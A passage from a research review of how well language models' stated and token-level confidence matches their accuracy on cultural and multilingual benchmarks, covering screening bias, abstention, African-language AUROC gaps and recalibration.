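In a separate run, Chen and colleagues asked the models to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Among the models for which they give exact results, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had the lowest ECE, at 0.341, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next had the highest, at 0.682. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most accurate model, had an ECE of 0.391. GPT-5.2's confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 34 points, though Chen and colleagues call its calibration reasonable.

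The prompt may have raised the models' confidence. It instructed each model to act as a cultural expert with encyclopedic knowledge, although it also included a warning against overstating that knowledge.

A bigger problem is how the questions were chosen. Annotators could test questions on commercial models before submitting them. The team then ran each question five times on GPT-5, DeepSeek V3 and Doubao, and flagged those the models answered correctly in more than three runs. Reviewers could revise or replace the flagged questions, or move them to an easier tier.

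This kind of screening can make even a perfectly calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose a model is 90% sure of each of 1,000 answers and gets 900 right. If question writers discard 800 of the questions it got right, 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones remain. The model is still 90% confident in each remaining answer, but only 50% of them are right. The effect is strongest for the models used in the screening, and weaker for other models the more their mistakes differ. Nobody knows how much of the MSQA gap comes from screening. Screening cannot explain why GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Next had such different ECEs on the same test, but it does mean the gap might be much smaller on ordinary questions about Thailand.

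The published ECEs also combine all 11 languages, so they cannot show whether the models were more overconfident in some languages than in others. Chen and colleagues collected the data needed to check this but did not publish calibration by language or ranking quality.

MSQA shows that many models from 2025 and 2026 were badly overconfident about difficult cultural facts. If their stated confidence stays near the top of the scale in every language, the gap between confidence and accuracy must be widest where accuracy is lowest. This is plausible, but only a breakdown by language could confirm it.

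### Answering nearly everything or declining often

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 handled uncertainty very differently. The table shows what happened to every 100 questions.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.9 | 29.6 | 2.6 | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.1 | 43.2 | 1.7 | 56.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.1 | 34.1 | 17.8 | 58.5% |
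| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.5 | 21.7 | 38.8 | 64.5% |

Claude Opus 4.7 gave the fewest wrong answers of the 21 models but came seventh because the main score penalises abstention heavily. If the score deducted one point for each wrong answer, as in the marking schemes that Kalai and colleagues proposed, Claude would rise to second with 17.8 points, behind Gemini with 38.3 and ahead of GPT-5.5 with 11.9. If it deducted three points, every model would score below zero, so each would have done better to decline every question.

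The low scores of Claude Opus 4.7 in Chinese (11.3), Thai (16.9) and Russian (30.8) seem to reflect abstention. If the model had attempted every question in these three languages, its scores would imply about 276 wrong answers per run, but Chen and colleagues' totals show only about 231 across all 11 languages. They treat the Chinese and Thai scores as a collapse in cultural coverage, and their appendices neither explain the scores nor give abstention rates by language.

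If the model's answers in these languages were right as often as its answers overall, it would have declined roughly 90% of the Chinese questions, 85% of the Thai ones and 69% of the Russian ones. Those refusals would make up two-thirds of all its abstentions. Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 43.9 in Chinese and 51.0 in Thai, and its successor is unlikely to have lost enough knowledge to explain its lower scores.

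So the low scores mostly reflect missing answers and don't show that the model had a good sense of what it didn't know. Doubt about individual facts is unlikely to explain why it didn't answer in Chinese but ranked second of the 21 models in Korean. A safety rule, a formatting fault or some other quirk specific to those languages could have produced the same pattern.

### Repeated answers, translation and web search

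Chen and colleagues also tried three ways of getting better answers. The first was to ask the same question up to 32 times. They scored the replies in two ways, counting a question as correct if any reply was right (best of N) or only if every reply was right (worst of N). The gap between the two scores grew large, which they interpret as a sign of unstable knowledge.

Some of that divergence is expected from repeated sampling alone. A model with a 10% chance of answering correctly has a 97% chance of being right at least once in 32 independent attempts, and almost no chance of being right every time. Users also couldn't achieve the best-of-N score in practice, because picking out the right reply requires already knowing the answer. But as with the invented birthdays, a user who sees more than one reply can still treat disagreement between them as a warning.

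The other two methods were translation into English and web search, and they produced small gains:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Original language, no search | 21.1 |
| English translation, no search | 25.5 |
| Original language with search | 25.9 |
| English translation with search | 25.8 |

Translation helped a little even though English evidence for these facts was rare, so the models must have had some knowledge that they didn't use when questions were in the original wording. Combining translation with search brought no further gain. With search, GPT-5.2 and Doubao 2.0 Lite gained 4 to 5 points, while DeepSeek V3.2 stayed at 18.5%. Chen and colleagues suggest that search engines index local sources badly and that models sometimes fail to use the search results. They tested only one search system and could not connect Gemini 3.1 Pro to it. An assistant that can search repeatedly and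 open pages might do better.

These scores don't match the main results. DeepSeek V3.2 answered 39.0% of the questions correctly in the main test, more than twice its score here. Gemini's ECE of 0.391 is also higher than its main-test results would allow. Its error and abstention rates there add up to 32%, so uniform overconfidence could have produced an ECE of at most about 0.32. The side experiments may have used harder questions or stricter marking, so comparisons within each experiment are safer than comparisons with the main table.

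### Locally trained models

KoSimpleQA tests whether a model trained mainly on local text knows a culture better than a larger general model. Ko and colleagues gave their questions to open models with up to 70 billion parameters, the numbers set during training. The models all date from 2025 or earlier and include HyperCLOVA X SEED, Kanana and EXAONE, which Korean developers made.

The last column of the table below adds ECE to accuracy on attempted questions. The sum equals average stated confidence if a model is overconfident at every confidence level, which is likely with accuracy this low.

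| Model | Parameters | Correct | ECE | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperCLOVA X SEED | 14 billion | 31.6% | 0.615 | 95% |
| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | 28.3% | 0.700 | 98% |
| Kanana 1.5 | 8 billion | 27.7% | 0.641 | 92% |
| EXAONE 4.0 | 32 billion | 17.2% | 0.684 | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 15.6% | 0.714 | 87% |
| Qwen 3 | 32 billion | 10.5% | 0.819 | 93% |

HyperCLOVA X SEED answered twice as many questions correctly as Llama 3.1, a model five times its size. But on SimpleQA, a test of mostly English-language facts, Llama came first of the eight model families and HyperCLOVA X SEED came last. Local training does not always help. EXAONE did much worse than the slightly smaller Gemma 3, and VARCO, a Korean model with 8 billion parameters, only matched the Llama model of the same size. Most of the researchers work for Naver, which makes HyperCLOVA X.

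Ko and colleagues report that the more accurate models were also better calibrated, but the last column suggests that this was not because they were less confident. HyperCLOVA X SEED's confidence appears to have been about 95%, higher than Llama's 87%, and its ECE was lower only because it was right more often. Local training had improved its knowledge but not its ability to estimate how likely it was to be right.

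Screening also affects these figures. A question was included only if at least one of four commercial models, including one of Naver's own, answered it incorrectly. None of the four appears in the table, so the bias is probably milder than it would be for them.

Chen and colleagues found a similar local advantage in French, where the French-oriented CroissantLLM scored 13.1% and a general Qwen model of the same size scored 3.6%. The test had only 84 questions, so these scores represent 11 and 3 correct answers.

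### The same Korean facts in two languages

When Ko and colleagues translated their questions into English, the facts stayed the same but some models became far more willing to admit ignorance.

| Model | Language of question | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Korean | 15.6% | 84.1% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | English | 27.2% | 32.4% | 40.5% |
| HyperCLOVA X SEED 14B | Korean | 31.6% | 62.3% | 6.1% |
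| HyperCLOVA X SEED 14B | English | 8.5% | 46.7% | 44.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Korean | 28.3% | 71.7% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | English | 27.6% | 72.3% | 0.1% |

Llama almost never abstained in Korean, but it declined two in five questions in English. On the questions it attempted, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.714 in Korean and 0.298 in English. Screening cannot explain the difference, because the questions were the same in both languages. A Korean speaker who asked about Korea in Korean would have received more than twice as many wrong answers as someone who asked in English.

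This is some of the clearest evidence that a model's confidence does not simply follow its knowledge. Llama's developers may have used mainly English examples to teach it to decline questions, and Ko and colleagues list language-specific tuning among several possible causes. But the effect depends on the model, since Gemma 3 hardly ever abstained in either language. Korean also has far more text online than most languages, so the result shows that changing the language can have this effect, but not how often it does in poorly represented languages.

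Reasoning before answering does not reliably reduce overconfidence. A version of HyperCLOVA X SEED that writes out its reasoning first abstained on only 0.6% of the English questions. Reasoning raised its correct answers from 8.5% to 15.3% and its wrong answers from 46.7% to 84.1%, which is more than five extra wrong answers for each extra correct one. On the original Korean questions, reasoning lowered HyperCLOVA's expected calibration error from 0.615 to 0.558 but raised EXAONE's from 0.684 to 0.774.

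### Five Chinese-speaking regions

*RegioZH* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) breaks down calibration by region, which MSQA does not. It has 2,607 multiple-choice questions about expressions from mainland China, Taiwan, Hong Kong, Singapore and Malaysia. In Singapore and Malaysia, for example, a phrase that literally means "kicking a ball" can refer to Milo, a chocolate malt drink. A question may have several right options, and a model must choose all of them and no others.

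They tested 11 models for accuracy and three open ones for calibration. They measured confidence as token probability by scoring every possible combination of options.

| Region | Average accuracy, 11 models | Human accuracy | ECE, GLM-4 32B | ECE, Qwen3 30B | ECE, SeaLLMs-v3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 60.9% | 83.4% | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.19 |
| Mainland China | 58.1% | 85.6% | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
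| Malaysia | 54.2% | 78.1% | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Hong Kong | 39.4% | 81.5% | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Singapore | 31.5% | 79.5% | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.42 |

People found the Singaporean questions about as easy as the others, but the models did worse on them. All three models tested for calibration were also worst calibrated on the Singaporean questions. On its own, that would support the view that models are most overconfident where they know least.

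The Hong Kong results contradict this. Average accuracy was the second lowest there, yet all three models were best calibrated on that region. Two of them were worse calibrated on mainland China than on any region except Singapore, although the mainland presumably supplies most of their Chinese text. One possible explanation, which Zheng and colleagues did not test, is that much of the Hong Kong material is in Cantonese, which looks different from standard written Chinese and might make a model less certain. A Singaporean sentence can consist of ordinary words with a local meaning, which gives a model little sign that it could be misreading them, as with the taxi driver's offer in Iran.

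The size of the Singapore gap is also doubtful. Qwen3 got 36.5% of the Singaporean questions right when it wrote its own answers. When Zheng and colleagues scored the combinations to measure confidence, its top-ranked choice was right only 6.4% of the time, with an average confidence of 79%. The scoring method seems to have lowered the model's accuracy. With the same confidence and the accuracy of its written answers, the gap would have been about 42 points instead of 73. That is still large, but not clearly larger than the gaps for the other regions, where the method may also have changed accuracy.

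A separate check of the accuracy results accounted for the number of correct options per question. Hong Kong and Singapore still scored well below the other three regions, but their order reversed, with Hong Kong averaging 35.2% and Singapore 39.7%.

### Famous facts and local ones

Other tests cover far more places but measure accuracy but not confidence. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) contains more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages from 86 countries, mostly from local exams. It separates widely documented facts about a region from those found mainly in local sources, such as facts about traditional instruments and local historical figures.

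That distinction comes close to isolating the effect of thin representation. Four commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were on average 14.5 percentage points less accurate on the local facts. GPT-5.5 fell from 86.1% to 72.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 from 83.3% to 67.0%. If a model were equally confident about both kinds of fact, its overconfidence would be greater on the local ones by as much as its accuracy was lower. The models only had to pick a letter, and nobody has measured whether they are equally confident about both. GPT-5.5 also assigned the categories, and human annotators chose the same one in 76% of the cases they checked.

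All four commercial models answered the local questions better in the original language than in English. GPT-5.5 scored 72.5% in the original language and 63.4% in English. MSQA instead showed a small gain from asking in English, and *The Masked Advantage* also generally found English better. The studies may disagree because of differences in the models, the languages or the translations, so a traveller has no general rule for which language to ask in.

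Multiple-choice scores can also overstate what a model knows. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026), based on sources from the Igbo people of Nigeria, warns that listed options let a model answer by pattern-matching, without understanding. Most of the models in that study already had gaps in cultural knowledge in English, and these did not become significantly worse in Igbo. The decline in Igbo was mainly in the quality of the language. By contrast, Gali, Belay and colleagues (2026), in *AfriNORM*, found that accuracy on multiple-choice questions about African norms and taboos was high in English and much lower in Yoruba. The two studies differ in format, subject and language, so their results don't directly conflict. But a high score on a multiple-choice test in English is weak evidence that a model knows an African culture well.

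Models also do not reliably apply what they can recall. The models in *TALES* answered 77% of questions about Indian culture correctly in English, and their accuracy was about 17 percentage points lower in Indian languages. Yet they misrepresented some of the same facts when they wrote stories. In *ScopeBench*, six models could tell universal social norms from local ones at least 97% of the time. But when they were shown plausible statements that misapplied those norms, they accepted the mistake or added a new one in 40% to 42% of cases. A test of isolated facts may therefore underestimate how often a model misleads someone in conversation.

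### Newer models and untested places

*PUMA* (2026), which uses images and documents from Poland, is one of the few tests of local knowledge that include models released since mid-2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 averaged 78.0, compared with 61.7 for Claude Opus 4.7. The score on contemporary Polish life rose from 36 to 62 between the two models but remained the lowest of the six categories. Newer models evidently know more about at least one well-documented country, but higher scores don't show whether their confidence has come closer to their accuracy.

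These tests give the least coverage to the cultures where overconfidence is likely to be worst. MSQA has no questions in Arabic, Hindi, Turkish or any African language, while KoSimpleQA covers one country and RegioZH covers one family of written varieties. INCLUDE-2.0 includes 32 African languages but measures only accuracy. Grimbly measured model confidence in African languages, but with translated exam questions.

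The Pacific has even less coverage, with 68 of the 2,348 culture-specific norms in *ScopeBench*, all from two countries. Indigenous peoples appear in MSQA through single questions, such as one about the Murut Kolor gong and another about the name for Māori-influenced English in New Zealand. Those questions count towards the Malay and English scores, so a model could fail all of them without the results showing this separately.

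## Comparisons of confidence across languages at equal difficulty

A model may be overconfident in a language where it makes many mistakes, such as Yoruba, because its confidence matches its accuracy less well in Yoruba than in English, even on equally hard questions. Or the questions may be harder for it in Yoruba, in which case it would be just as overconfident about English questions that it finds equally hard.

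The fix depends on the cause of the overconfidence. If the questions' difficulty is the whole cause, teaching the model more Yoruba should bring its accuracy closer to its confidence. If the confidence signal itself is weaker, it needs separate work. The user gets the same misleading answer in both cases, and a lack of Yoruba text could be to blame in both, since it is a likely reason the questions are hard.

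### Overconfidence on hard questions in English

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of English questions. The researchers preregistered the study, committing to an analysis plan beforehand. On average, the models stated 88% confidence in their answers and were right 79% of the time.

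The gap between confidence and accuracy depended heavily on the questions. Llama 3.1 70B got 95.4% of a set of science questions right, with a stated confidence of 94.7%. On logic puzzles from the American law school entrance test, its accuracy fell to 38.4%, but its stated confidence fell only to 89.5%. Nearly all the models were underconfident on the two easiest sets. Psychologists have known this pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard–easy effect.

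Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, a test that varies only difficulty, because science questions and logic puzzles differ in other ways too. It gives a model an American's sex and an age the person has reached, and asks it to guess the age of death. The model also states how likely its guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the actual age at death. The researchers calculate the real probability from official life tables. For each age in the range, they multiply the chance of living to that age by the chance of dying at it, then add the results.

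With a margin of one year, the models stated 34.2% confidence on average and the real probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5% and the real probability was 92.0%. Their confidence rose with the wider margin, but by less than the real probability did.

Michael and colleagues explain this as regression to the mean. Confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so it responds only partly when a task gets harder or easier. Claude Haiku 3 hardly lowered its confidence as the task got harder, while models that reason before answering adjusted theirs to the difficulty much better. Some of these models may have memorised the life tables, but Claude Sonnet 3.7 also did much better than Haiku and showed almost no sign of memorisation.

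The study was entirely in English, but its results predict that in Chichewa, accuracy would be low, confidence would fall by less than accuracy, and the model would look overconfident even if its confidence worked exactly as it does in English. This prediction doesn't always hold. In the *RegioZH* test of Chinese-speaking regions, models had the second-lowest accuracy on Hong Kong expressions but the best calibration.

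### Why calibration error cannot settle the question

The usual measure of calibration has difficulty built into it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, work through the simplest case, a model that gives every answer the same confidence *q*. If its accuracy *a* is lower than that, then

ECE = q − a

Equal confidence in two languages therefore produces a higher ECE in the one where the model is right less often.

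Yang and colleagues compared the calibration of pairs of models, using three adjustments to make each comparison fairer. In 72% of 120 comparisons, at least one adjustment reversed which model appeared better calibrated. The same arithmetic applies to comparisons between languages. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) relates the quality of confidence to the amount of data in more than 100 languages but, as Grimbly points out, does not adjust for lower accuracy outside English.

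Ranking quality (AUROC) avoids part of this problem because it depends on how confidence is distributed within the right answers and within the wrong ones, not on the number of each. It is still affected by the mix of easy and hard questions, and most of the argument about African languages depends on that mix.

### Sixteen African languages and English

Grimbly's main test is AfriMMLU, which has 500 four-option exam questions in five subjects, including geography and elementary mathematics. Professional translators translated the questions from English into 16 African languages, including Swahili, Hausa, Ewe and Twi. Grimbly asked each question four times, reordering the options so that a model's preference for a particular letter would average out. In a second test, AfriXNLI, models judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

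Most of the results come from seven open models released in 2024 or 2025. Grimbly left out three others, which had extra training in African languages, because they scored no better than guessing even in English. The table shows how well the seven models' token probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones on AfriMMLU, where guessing would give 25% accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy, English | Accuracy, African languages | AUROC, English | AUROC, African languages |
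|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse 8B | 55% | 31% | 0.728 | 0.544 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61% | 33% | 0.792 | 0.604 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69% | 34% | 0.818 | 0.575 |
| Qwen3 8B | 69% | 33% | 0.766 | 0.579 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69% | 38% | 0.836 | 0.630 |
| Qwen3 32B | 80% | 40% | 0.878 | 0.631 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 82% | 39% | 0.895 | 0.631 |

Across the seven models, AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, averaged 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. The averages on AfriXNLI were similar, at 0.78 and 0.58. The scores in the African languages were only somewhat better than chance.

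Larger models had a wider gap. Between the 1.5-billion and 32-billion versions of Qwen2.5, accuracy rose from 55% to 82% in English but only from 30% to 39% in the African languages, and ranking quality rose with accuracy. When Grimbly plotted every model in every language, English and African results lay close to a single curve, along which AUROC rose by about 0.06 for every ten points of accuracy. Because the points come from different models and different questions, the curve can't show what happens when difficulty is equal, although it seems to support difficulty as the explanation.

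### Matching accuracy and matching difficulty

To compare questions of equal difficulty, Grimbly scored how hard each English question is. One score was the share of 5,226 other open models on a public leaderboard that had answered the question wrongly. Another used the mistakes of the other models in the study. The table shows how far English led the African languages in AUROC under each comparison, with negative numbers where the African languages did better.

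| English questions in the comparison | English lead, difficulty from leaderboard models | English lead, difficulty from the other tested models |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 0.216 | 0.216 |
| Only the hardest, until English accuracy is as low as African accuracy | −0.015 | −0.024 |
| The same hard questions in both English and the African languages | 0.046 | 0.062 |
| All of them, with more weight on hard ones until accuracy matches | 0.001 | 0.048 |
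| All of them, compared within groups of equal English difficulty | 0.191 | 0.157 |

The gap nearly disappears when accuracy is held constant, but most of it remains when difficulty is held constant. Both calculations are sound, and their results differ because they control for different things.

AUROC can fall when only hard questions remain. Suppose a model answers 50 easy English questions, gets 90% right and gives each answer 95% confidence. It also answers 50 hard ones, gets 30% right and gives each answer 75% confidence. Its AUROC over all 100 is 0.81, because most right answers are to easy questions and most wrong ones are to hard questions. On the hard questions alone, every answer has the same confidence, so AUROC drops to 0.5. The model's confidence never distinguished right answers from wrong ones among questions of the same difficulty.

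Grimbly found the same tendency in real models, though less extreme. On the hardest tenth of the English questions, AUROC was 0.54, lower than the 0.60 for all African-language questions. Keeping only hard questions therefore lowers the English AUROC to the African-language level, because it removes the easy questions that made English confidence look good. Randomly discarding correct English answers, which lowers accuracy without changing the mix of difficulty, left the gap as large as before.

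Grimbly sorted the questions into ten groups by difficulty, calculated AUROC separately in each and averaged the results. Between 54% and 91% of the gap between English and the other languages remained, depending on the difficulty score and how the groups were weighted, and a gap remained for each of the seven models. This suggests that English's advantage is only partly due to telling easy questions from hard ones.

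The weakness of this comparison is that "equal difficulty" means equal difficulty in English. In the four easiest groups, the models were 46 to 56 points less accurate in the African languages than in English. A question that nearly every model can answer in English may be close to guesswork in Wolof, and across questions the two accuracies correlated at only 0.35. English had a large lead in AUROC in the groups where it had a large lead in accuracy, and the fitted AUROC lead was near zero where accuracy was equal.

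Equal accuracy occurred mainly among the hardest questions, where the models were close to guessing in both languages and no confidence signal could do well. Grimbly concludes that the remaining gap could come from a weaker confidence signal or from harder questions. Separating these explanations would require many questions that the models answer equally well in both languages and well above chance, and AfriMMLU has almost none. Grimbly recommends reporting an adjusted gap beside the raw one. That seems right, because the accuracy-matched result alone would lead readers to conclude that the African languages have no particular problem, while the raw result alone would hide how poorly English confidence works on hard questions.

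Over all questions, ECE was 0.19 higher in the African languages than in English, but it was 0.09 lower than on the hardest English questions, because the models answered many of those confidently and wrongly. The hard–easy effect therefore also appears within English on the same test.

Differences in difficulty may not fully explain why calibration varies across languages. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) found that language was still associated with calibration after they controlled for accuracy, though all seven languages they studied have plenty of text online.

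### Stated confidence in African languages

The results so far use token probabilities to measure confidence, but Grimbly also asked the seven models to state their confidence as a percentage. The next table covers AfriMMLU questions for which both methods gave a usable answer. Its last column estimates average confidence by adding accuracy and ECE, as in the *KoSimpleQA* table.

| Confidence signal | Language | Accuracy | ECE | Implied average confidence |
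|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | English | 70.9% | 0.231 | 94% |
| Token probability | African languages | 35.7% | 0.429 | 79% |
| Stated confidence | English | 71.0% | 0.231 | 94% |
| Stated confidence | African languages | 36.5% | 0.561 | 93% |

Token probability and stated confidence were equally well calibrated in English, but stated confidence was clearly the worse calibrated of the two in the African languages. If the implied averages are close to the truth, token probability fell by about 15 points between English and the African languages, less than half as much as accuracy did, and stated confidence barely fell at all.

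This breakdown by language, which *MSQA* lacked, supports the suspicion that stated confidence stays near the top of the scale regardless of accuracy. Stated confidence also distinguished correct from incorrect answers less well in the African languages, with an AUROC of 0.55.

The effect ranged from nothing for Qwen2.5 32B to 0.286 for Llama 3.1 8B. Asking for a percentage also changed some answers. The two prompts led to the same choice on only 73% of African-language questions. The difference in calibration was still 0.105 on the questions where the choices agreed, so the changed answers don't account for most of it. But those questions may be unusual, and on AfriXNLI the difference was only 0.009. A cleaner experiment would fix the answer first and then ask for the model's confidence in it.

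### How many questions a model can answer at its English error rate

AUROC is hard to translate into consequences, so Grimbly also calculated an answered share. Suppose a health service lets a chatbot answer the questions it is most confident about and passes the rest to a nurse. The answered share is the proportion of Hausa questions the chatbot can handle without making more mistakes per answer than it does in English.

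This example uses ten answers, sorted from most to least confident, and an error limit of 20%. The table shows the error rate if the model answers every question down to that row. The last column shows what that rate would be if all the right answers came first.

| Answers given | Latest answer | Error rate so far | Error rate with perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | Right | 0% | 0% |
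| 3 | Wrong | 33% | 0% |
| 4 | Right | 25% | 0% |
| 5 | Right | 20% | 0% |
| 6 | Wrong | 33% | 17% |
| 7 | Wrong | 43% | 29% |
| 8 | Wrong | 50% | 38% |
| 9 | Right | 44% | 44% |
| 10 | Wrong | 50% | 50% |

The model can answer five questions, since one mistake in five is exactly 20%. The error rate is over the limit after three and four answers, but the measure is the largest number of answers that meets the limit. With perfect ranking the model could answer six, because one wrong answer after the five right ones keeps the error rate under 20%. It could not answer all ten under any ranking, because half of the answers are wrong.

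For real models, Grimbly set the error limit at each model's error rate on all the English questions, so the share of questions answered in English is 100% by definition. In the African languages, the share was 7.6% (95% interval 5.1% to 10.4%). If the same answers had been ranked perfectly, the share would have been 50.8%.

The 50.8% follows from accuracy alone. With perfect ranking, a model gives all its right answers and adds wrong ones until it reaches the limit, so the share is its African accuracy divided by its English accuracy. Low accuracy therefore explains the fall from 100% to about 51%, and imperfect ranking explains the further fall to 7.6%.

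Swahili had the highest share, at about 20%, and most languages were below 10%. A stronger model didn't always have a higher share. Gemma 2 9B could answer 13% and Qwen2.5 32B only 7%, although their accuracy in African languages was almost the same. The Qwen model makes fewer mistakes in English, so its error limit was stricter, at about 18% compared with 31% for Gemma.

These limits are generous by the standards of a health service, yet to meet them the models would have had to decline to answer more than nine questions in ten. Grimbly also chose each cut-off with the correct answers in hand, whereas a developer would have to choose it on one set of questions and hope that it held on the next. The measure is also sensitive to small changes, because a few mistakes among the most confident answers can use up the errors allowed.

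Agreement across samples did no better. The answered share was zero for the three models that Grimbly tested with both 10 and 40 repeated answers. A likely reason is that many answers tie at full agreement, so the model must accept or reject them all together, and too many are wrong.

### Recalibration that keeps the order

Developers often repair overconfidence by recalibrating, which means converting each confidence score into a more realistic one. Grimbly used Platt scaling. It puts a confidence *p* on a scale of log-odds, where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), and then shifts and stretches that scale:

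logit(new confidence) = A × logit(p) + B, with A > 0

The two constants come from a sample of answers already marked right or wrong. Because A is positive, a higher original score always leads to a higher new one.

In the ten-answer example, suppose the original confidence scores were 99, 97, 96, 95, 93, 92, 90, 88, 85 and 80%. Their average is above 91%, although only half of the answers are right. With A = 1 and B = −2.6, the scores become 88, 71, 64, 59, 50, 46, 40, 35, 30 and 23%, which average about 50%. This removes the overall overconfidence, but the wrong answer in third place stays there. The cut-off that admits five answers moves from 93% to 50% and still admits the same five.

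Grimbly's results are consistent with this reasoning. Platt scaling, fitted separately for each model and language, cut the average ECE in the African languages from 0.43 to about 0.05 on held-out questions. The share of those questions that the models answered stayed at 7.5%. Scaling also lowered the ECE of stated confidence to 0.04 but left its AUROC near chance.

Recalibration is still useful when users can see the confidence score. It can also help a service that applies one cut-off to several languages, since fitting each language separately lowers the Wolof scores relative to the English ones. But it doesn't change how the Wolof answers rank against each other, so the service still can't tell which of them to trust. To do that, it needs a signal that ranks them differently or a more accurate model.

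### Newer models and commercial services

Grimbly's models are small and one to two years old. Several studies from late 2026 cover newer systems called decision models, which return a probability for each of a fixed set of options instead of writing a reply. Software uses them to sort requests or block harmful messages.

Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, tested 25 open decision models with 26 to 57 billion parameters in 14 languages. Accuracy was around 90% in English and averaged 3.5 points lower in the other languages. Confidence fell by 1.8 points, about half as much. In Tamil, accuracy fell by 7.8 points and confidence by 5.0. Confidence thus responds only partly to differences in accuracy between languages, as Michael and colleagues saw in English.

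Differences in ranking were much smaller than in Grimbly's study. AUROC was 0.889 in English and averaged 0.867 in the other languages. On the questions matched between English and Tamil, it fell from 0.895 in English to 0.853 in Tamil. The practical effect was still large. With a confidence cut-off that made accepted answers 95% accurate in English, the models could answer 85% of English questions. The same cut-off gave 90% accuracy in Tamil, doubling the error rate among accepted answers. To restore 95% accuracy in Tamil, the models could answer only 60% of the questions.

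Du and colleagues treated translations of the same question as equally difficult, but when they replaced human translations with ones made by a language model, accuracy rose in every case they compared. On a reading test, accuracy in Tamil went from 15.3 points below English to 6.2 points below. Human translations may be harder because they follow the English wording less closely. Some of the measured difference between languages therefore comes from the choice of translator.

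Difficulty also depends on the model. In Tamil, all eight models built on Alibaba's Qwen3.8 lost 13.6 to 17.8 points of accuracy, while the other 17 lost 2.9 to 5.7 on the same questions. A single difficulty score per question can't reflect this difference, so there may be no single level of "equal difficulty" at which to compare languages.

Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, avoided part of this problem by comparing a model's confidence in two languages only on requests it understood correctly in both. They gave commercial decision models from OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity 1,000 short voice-assistant requests, each in 51 languages. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna recognised "hey siri what's the time" as a question about the time in English, Swahili and Javanese, but its confidence was 0.98 in English, 0.52 in Swahili and 0.30 in Javanese. Software with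 a cut-off of 0.9 would act on the English request and pass the other two to a person.

Across all the languages, correctly understood requests cleared the confidence cut-off 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points more often in English. This looks like underconfidence in the other languages, and the accepted requests on this task were rarely wrong in any language. But the same model can be overconfident on a different task. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, up to 29% of the answers that gpt-6-luna gave with at least 0.9 confidence were wrong, with Urdu the worst.

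Yao and colleagues also equalized the proportion of right answers across languages, and English still led by 6.9 to 9.0 points. That adjustment resembles Grimbly's random discarding, so it does not change the mix of easy and hard requests. When they gave each language its own cut-off, aiming for a 5% error rate, the share of requests the models could act on was 17 to 19 points higher in English than in the average other language.

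To test whether the non-English versions are harder only because they are translations, Yao and colleagues used requests written by native speakers of 16 African languages and translated into English. Among requests understood in both versions, the English version cleared the cut-off 25 to 33 points more often. Translation into the African language therefore can't be the cause, though the originals may still be harder for the models.

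Calibration and ranking can also change independently outside English. Fadli, Rusdah and colleagues (2026), in *Does System One Transfer?*, gave a commercial decision model called Jev the same sentences in Indonesian and in regional languages such as Acehnese, Balinese and Buginese, and asked it to identify either the sentiment, positive or negative, or the emotion. They had predicted that both calibration and ranking would be worse in the regional languages. Calibration error did not grow, but the ranking of right answers above wrong ones got worse in all three of their datasets, which an evaluation reporting only ECE would not have shown.

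### Translated exams and local knowledge

All of these studies test language much more than knowledge of a place. Translating the AfriMMLU questions back into English raised accuracy by 9 points and closed about a quarter of the gap in AUROC at equal English difficulty, so part of the problem is that the models read the language less well. On elementary mathematics, where the options are mostly numbers, the raw gap was about half as large.

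None of these comparisons tests questions asked in English about a poorly represented culture, such as a question about a Yoruba funeral. The familiar wording may keep the model's confidence high even when its answer is wrong. The gap between confidence and accuracy could then be wider than in a translated exam, where unfamiliar text at least lowers the token probability.

The multiple-choice format is another limit, since the probability a model gives to a letter may be a poor guide to how reliable a paragraph of its advice is. Grimbly's instructions were in English even when the question was not. Translators worked from a French version to produce the Ewe, Lingala and Wolof questions, which adds another chance for errors. Seven of the ten models in the wider analysis belong to the Qwen family, so the results may partly reflect how one company trains its models.

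## Audits of what models assume when no country is named

People who ask about taxes, school or emergency numbers often leave out the country because it is obvious to them. A chatbot can then ask which country they mean, compare several, stay general or pick one. Researchers study that choice by leaving the place out of a prompt and recording which place the answer supplies.

Which country a model assumes matters for overconfidence because advice that is accurate for one country can be wrong for someone who lives in another. Suppose a model is right about American benefit rules 95% of the time, and 40% of the people who ask in English live in the United States. If it always answers for the United States with 95% confidence, its advice is correct for only about 38% of the people who ask, plus anyone whose own country has the same rule.

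### Sixty public topics in English and Chinese

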